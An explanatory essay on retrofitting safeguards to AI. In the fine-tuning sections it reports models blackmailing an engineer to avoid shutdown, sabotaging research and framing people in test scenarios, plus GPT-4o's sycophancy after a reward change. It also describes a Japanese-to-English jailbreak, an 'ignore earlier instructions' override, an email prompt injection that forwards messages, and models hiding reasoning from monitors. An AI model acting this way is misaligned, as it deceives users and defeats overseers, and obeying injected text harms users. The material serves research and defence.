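By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could tell from early use that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts in front of every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Neither change required users to install anything.

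The fault came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives them 4 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8 if the main reward counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 7 to 6 if the two rewards count equally. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward in roughly this way.

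OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the update with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later described this as "the wrong call".

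Browser makers testing TLS 1.3 could count the connections that failed. Sycophancy is harder to detect, because users may give a sycophantic answer a thumbs-up, and an A/B test can then record the fault as an improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour went against the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, which has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had a rule against sycophancy but did not test for it before release. It has since promised to add such a test, and to block releases over behavioural problems even when users seem happy.

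The episode shows how quickly a provider can undo a change. It is weaker evidence about adding a new safeguard, because OpenAI could return to a better version. Users could also see this fault. If a model had been helping a few criminals instead, OpenAI would probably have received far fewer complaints.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove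 it.

Copies of a released model can be harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a tower, because someone can download the model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives examples from the report. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one. If a developer found a dangerous flaw in such a model, it would have no customer records showing who needed the corrected version.

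DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' broader warning that removing Chinese models once they were established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. That forecast relies heavily on the comparison with Huawei, but most companies can probably replace a model more easily than a carrier can replace equipment on its towers.

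The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that its owner would at least know what to replace. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models. Nobody could recall American models once downloaded either, so this proposal addresses the concern about China but not the difficulty of fixing downloaded models.

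A person with a copy of the weights can also undo the safety training. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing for a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which NIST has identified as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. A provider can screen requests and close accounts on a model it hosts, but not on a copy that someone else runs. In autumn 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the attacker had their own copy of the model, DeepSeek couldn't have cut them off.

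Developers of open-weight models therefore have to build in any lasting protection before they publish the weights. One option is to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This probably can't remove a model's hacking ability altogether, because much of hacking is ordinary programming. But every copy then has the same gap in its training, and a downloader can't fill it just by removing the model's tendency to refuse. They would have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

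### Older models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, which include large language models, since 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy, though some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to retrain an older model or recover all the information about its training data, and asks it to disclose and justify any such gaps.

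The Act is more lenient towards older high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, its operator generally has to follow them only if its design changes significantly. This spares companies from rebuilding old systems but also gives them a reason not to improve those systems.

The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. OpenAI could comply for a hosted model about as quickly as it withdrew the GPT-4o update. The publisher of an open-weight model could delete the file from its website but couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

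### Safety training and internet routing

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that safety training resembles the security that engineers added to BGP, the internet's routing protocol. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples, including harmful requests and suitable refusals. The model can already respond to far more kinds of request than these examples cover, so gaps remain. BGP was also in use before anyone added checks, and Williams-King and colleagues think redesigning it now would be very expensive.

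They illustrate the gaps with GPT-4o, which refused to say what tools a person would need to break into a car. It also refused a Japanese version of the question but answered when the Japanese text asked for a reply in English. The training data may have contained refusals in each language but none that mixed the two. The example is imperfect because the Japanese sentence asks how to damage a car, not how to break into one, but GPT-4o had refused the same sentence when it replied in Japanese.

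The comparison is right about when security was added but misleading about why gaps remain. If an address holder has published a correct ROA, a network that rejects invalid routes will catch every route that names the wrong origin. False origins still get through mostly because some holders haven't published ROAs and some networks don't check them. Safety training, however, can fail even when the developer has used every available method. Routing security has also done better than the comparison suggests, since most routes now have ROAs and nobody had to redesign BGP.

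Williams-King and colleagues accept that a secure layer on top of an insecure system can sometimes work. But for most of the problems they examine, they predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences, such as mathematical guarantees about a model's actions. They cite as a precedent the attempts to secure programs written in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite a program's memory. Decades of research on protecting these programs had little success, and the usual lasting solution is to write them in another language.

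### Whether training carries over to new situations

Fine-tuning would be a poor retrofit if it worked only in situations like its examples, because no developer can list every situation in advance. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It has used this fault to test whether fine-tuning has that limitation.

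*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fault largely to a gap in the safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own with tools such as email. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

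| Extra training data | Approximate size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | 1% |

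Showing the model thousands of examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas helped only a little, but adding reasons helped much more. Chats in which the AI gave advice, but never faced a dilemma itself, worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth as much data. Claude drafted each answer in these chats, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

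The team also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour, and the model trained on advice chats did best. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Training on the test can therefore leave a developer with a test that no longer detects the model's remaining misbehaviour.

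In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand.

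OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. A model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On realistic tests of chats and agents, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI calls these early results, and differences in the documents or the models could explain why they disagree with Anthropic's.

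In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, the Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because some methods generalize much better than others. But developers can't yet predict how far a particular method will generalize.

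Nobody in Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios was trying to trick the model, so the scenarios don't test the prediction that attackers will keep winning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, come closer to testing it. They had Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that Claude had not used in its search, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says the fixes did not reduce the models' general abilities.

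This weakens one part of Williams-King and colleagues' argument, that attackers have the advantage because defending takes much more effort than attacking. Claude tested each idea with about 30 minutes of training on a single graphics processor. But attackers can also use AI to automate their work. And a benchmark contains only attacks that someone has already written, whereas a real attacker can study a fix and try something else.

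### Instructions and data in the same text

An attacker can sometimes influence a model without having access to it, as in prompt injection. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarize her email. The application gives the model a single text containing the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the emails themselves. If a stranger has written an instruction in one of the emails, the model may follow it, for instance by forwarding her other messages.

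The weakness comes from how language models work. A model receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, over and over. An application can label an email as data, but the label consists of tokens too. The model may have learned to treat labeled text as data, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares this with an older attack on databases. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article, which the centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a website, such as the box for a customer's name. A carelessly written program pastes that text into its own command, and the database carries out both. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's command and the customer's name separately, so that the database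 never treats the name as a command.

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites. After a decade of data leaks, developers had better tools with safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection as companies add language models to most of their software. Prompt injection may have no equivalent remedy, because a model has no separate channel for data, and he thinks developers may never be able to prevent it completely.

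Developers can partly defend a model by training it to give its developer's instructions priority over other text, marking outside text as data, or using a second program to look for attacks. OpenAI introduced this kind of priority training in July 2024. Williams-King and colleagues report that for 22 months before then, a simple request to ignore earlier instructions had worked on OpenAI's leading models, and that later attacks still exploited the same confusion about which instructions to follow. David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

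He recommends using ordinary software to limit the damage a misled model can do. One rule is that a model reading text from an outsider should have no more power than the outsider. When the assistant opens a stranger's email, the application would switch off its access to the employee's other messages and the payment system. An instruction in the email could still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant send money. The application should also log the model's failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries.

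A developer can adopt this rule without anyone else's cooperation, and it protects users immediately, as the 2008 patch did for DNS resolvers. But the rule makes the assistant less useful, because a company may want one precisely so that it can read a supplier's email and pay the invoice. Employees would notice the restriction every day, whereas an attack might never come, so developers will be tempted to relax it. David C advises that a company that can't accept the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

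### Where the comparison with protocols breaks down

Engineers securing internet protocols already had a remedy in digital signatures, and the hard part was getting people to use them. But many weaknesses in AI agents have no robust technical solution yet, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledged in October 2026. This makes safeguards for models harder to add than security for protocols. Free tools, warnings and government orders helped spread HTTPS, but they could spread only partial protection against prompt injection. If lawmakers required a particular defence now, they might also commit companies to one that attackers soon defeat.

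Developers replace models within months, while SMTP has been in use since 1982. New models can bring better safeguards to people who upgrade for other reasons, much as browser updates brought TLS 1.3 to people who had never heard of it. But developers have to retest the safeguards each time, because the new model may have different weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with phishing, which exploits human habits that hardly change.

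A new model can also make an existing safeguard less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning may therefore miss more. Frequent replacement also doesn't remove old open-weight models, which remain usable as long as someone keeps a copy.

The provider of a hosted model can also add safeguards alone, whereas BGPsec needs every network on a path to take part. This is a large advantage for faults like sycophancy, which mainly harm the provider's own users. It helps less against cyberattacks, because attackers can switch to another provider or download an open-weight model. Browser makers can remove a bad certificate authority from their lists of trusted authorities, but no company has similar control over which models an attacker uses.

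## Labelling AI-generated media

A company can't control where a generated image goes, but it can mark the image so that people who see it later can learn where it came from. Marking is a retrofit, because image generators were popular before most of them marked anything. Like email authentication, it also depends on both a publishing side and a checking side. The makers of image generators have to add the marks, and social media platforms have to read them and show labels to users.

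### One image from generator to feed

Suppose someone asks Google's Gemini for a photograph of a flooded railway station and posts it on Instagram. Gemini marks the image in two ways.

The first mark is signed metadata stored in the file alongside the pixels. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The manifest contains a hash of the file, and the signer's certificate is verified through a chain of trust, like a website's.

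The second mark is SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which is embedded in the image's pixels. A simplified watermark could work by secretly splitting a million-pixel image at random into two equal groups of pixels, A and B, then raising the brightness of every A pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 and lowering that of every B pixel by 1. Nobody can see the change. In an unmarked image, the average brightness of the two groups would differ by only about 0.1 by chance, so a difference of 2 reveals the mark to anyone who knows the groups. Compression alters individual pixels, but most of those changes cancel out in the averages. Cropping would misalign this simple pattern. SynthID uses neural networks to embed and detect a sturdier one, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists its robustness to common edits as over 99%.

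When the user uploads the image, Instagram makes its own compressed copy. Platforms often discard metadata, including the manifest, at this point to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Instagram can still add a label if it reads the manifest before discarding it. Keeping the old manifest wouldn't be enough, because compression changes the file and the hash no longer matches. The platform would have to sign a new manifest that records its changes.

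A screenshot also loses the manifest, but the watermark usually survives. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) downloaded their own test posts from four platforms and found that most of the original marks had disappeared, but the ones that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect remained.

Anyone can check a C2PA signature, but only a program that knows the hidden pattern can find a watermark. No watermark is safe from a determined attacker who knows how it works, so the owner has a reason to keep the detector private, which makes it harder for other companies to check for the mark.

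Users can still miss the label, because Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. In Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues' data, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible without clicking.

### What a label proves, and what a missing one proves

Like any valid signature, a valid manifest shows who signed it, not that the picture is truthful. Someone could use a camera that signs its pictures to photograph a screen displaying the flooded station, and the manifest would correctly record that a camera took the photograph. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, so a checker can't detect changes to those parts.

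A missing label is much weaker evidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated, and a platform labels 61% of those and no genuine ones. That leaves 878 unlabelled posts, of which 78, or 9%, are AI-generated. If the platform labels only 33%, the share is 14%. A missing label therefore reduces the chance that a post is AI-generated from 20% to only 9% or 14%.

Labelling is even less useful against deliberate fakes, because the person posting one can strip the metadata or use a generator that adds no marks. Labels may even help such fakes. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

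### How many generators mark their output

For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then examined the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors, and read each system's documentation.

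| Type of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Apps and websites that name another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Open models run on the Hugging Face website | 10 | 2 |
| Apps and websites that don't say whose model they use | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The total of 19 is generous because it includes five systems that marked only some of their images. It could also be slightly low, since the researchers couldn't detect a watermark if its owner had neither mentioned it nor released a detector. Twelve of the 19 relied on metadata, and only Gemini combined metadata with an invisible watermark. Nine systems had visible marks, and five of those let users remove them, in some cases by paying.

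By September 2026 the best-known tools were marking nearly all their output. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools, and 15 of the files carried machine-readable marks. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible logo. Most of the ten tools belong to companies with their own models, which had already done well in 2025, so the result doesn't show whether the small apps have improved.

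### Whether platforms read the marks

In an early test, The Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA data intact, to eight platforms. None of them kept the data, and only YouTube gave any indication that the video was AI-generated.

Two larger tests followed in 2026. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted 17 files from a new account on 21 September and checked for labels 24 hours later.

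| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues' test, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's jump probably reflects some real improvement, but the tests used different tools and the second was small. Indicator also found that the result could depend on the device used to upload.

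In September, the four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Excluding Luma's files, which had no machine-readable mark, they labelled 34 of 52 (65%), so they missed about a third of the marked uploads. TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) announced that the company would label uploads using C2PA data, but in September 2026 TikTok missed four files with valid C2PA signatures, from Adobe, OpenAI and Runway.

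Platforms were much better at labelling media made with their owners' tools. They labelled all six cases: Instagram the Meta AI image, TikTok both CapCut files, X both Grok files and YouTube the Gemini video. They labelled 30 of the other 53 cases, or 57%.

Those uploads were easy cases, since nobody had tried to hide anything. To test ordinary posts, the team collected 10,722 by searching for AI-related words and for unrelated words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". Three of the researchers examined a random 500, with at least two judging each post. Among the 400 posts from the searches unrelated to AI, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With only 43 deepfakes, sampling error alone is about 14 percentage points either way. The team also counted only clear cases, so it may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts had a platform label even though the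 researchers saw no clear sign of AI in them.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California have both made marking compulsory, but they put the duties on different parties.

| From | Law | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of new systems that generate images, audio, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it |
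| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes | Tell viewers |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer visible ones, and supply a free detection tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August | Mark the output, as new systems must |
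| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect marks, show users what they contain, and not knowingly strip them |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Websites that offer AI models for download | Not offer systems that lack the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Include hidden marks showing a recording's origin |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives existing systems four extra months to comply. An earlier proposal would have allowed six, according to the law firm CMS. Older general-purpose models received two years under other parts of the Act. Providers don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August. California instead postponed its rules for all providers, from January to August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations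 Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025).

The AI Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but it doesn't name a technique. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the European Commission has found no single method that is good enough, so providers have to combine several, such as metadata and a watermark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

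The AI Act doesn't make platforms read any of these marks. The EU's separate Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do so, but they may choose others. California directly regulates how platforms check for marks. The final wording, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), exempts platforms from acting on marks that don't work with "widely adopted specifications" from a recognised standards body. Platforms will therefore find it hard to ignore C2PA data but could probably ignore another company's private watermark.

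### Open models

The AI Act's marking rule applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, but not to the models inside them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission only encourages model developers to build marks in. A company can therefore publish the weights of an image model that doesn't mark its output. Anyone who builds a public website around that model has to mark the images it produces, even if the software is open source. But someone who runs the model at home can produce unmarked images, and the Act's duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity.

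Developers of open models have sometimes supplied a watermark anyway. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models are behind many of the apps in the 2025 study, use a free watermarking program with some of their models. The program adds the mark after the model has made the image, so developers who skip that step get unmarked images. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig couldn't find the watermark in many of the systems built on those models. They recommend building it into the image-making process, so that developers would have to work to remove it.

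California's rule for download sites could help here. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* (2025) notes that the rule also covers tools designed to remove the marks, and that each violation of the Act carries a $5,000 penalty. A site such as Hugging Face would then have a reason to reject systems that don't mark their output, much as Chrome rejects certificates without transparency receipts. The rule can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

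### Who gains from a mark

A bank signs its email so that customers can recognise genuine messages, but many people who generate images don't want them recognised as AI-generated. Some apps charge to remove visible marks. Creators have a reason to remove them, because labelled posts got fewer reactions in studies cited by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues. News photographers have more reason to sign their pictures, since they may want to prove that a picture came from a camera. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its photographs.

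Most generator companies therefore gain little from marking their output, even once platforms check for marks. The exceptions are companies that own both a generator and a platform. Google can mark Gemini's videos and read the marks on YouTube without anyone else's help, just as an organisation could install SSH at both ends of its own connections. Such companies also want to keep generated images out of their training data, since models trained on AI output can get worse. This may explain why they adopted marks before any law required them.

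Large platforms can't require manifests the way Gmail requires authentication. Gmail can refuse unauthenticated mail because every honest bulk sender can authenticate it. If Instagram refused images without a manifest, it would block nearly all genuine photographs, because few cameras sign them. That could change slowly after 2028, when California's rule for new cameras takes effect, though people will keep using their old ones. Until then, the few companies that make the leading image models are better placed to act, because a mark built into their models would reach thousands of apps built on them.

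Most generators will probably do no more than the legal minimum, as happened with DMARC, where many domain owners stayed at "none". About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) tells signatories that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code, so they have little to gain from doing more. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), which is about marks in text, points out that the AI Act requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit, and warns that marking could become a "compliance ritual". Still, the code asks for several layers of marking, which is more than almost any generator in the 2025 study provided.

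Platforms have more reason to exceed the minimum, because unmarked fakes annoy their users and can bring trouble with regulators. In May 2026 YouTube introduced its own system for detecting AI content, and it labelled the Luma video in September even though the file had no machine-readable mark. Such detection can also mislabel real work as AI-generated. YouTube lets creators remove the labels its detector adds, but *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which examined platforms' policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal an AI label on their own work.
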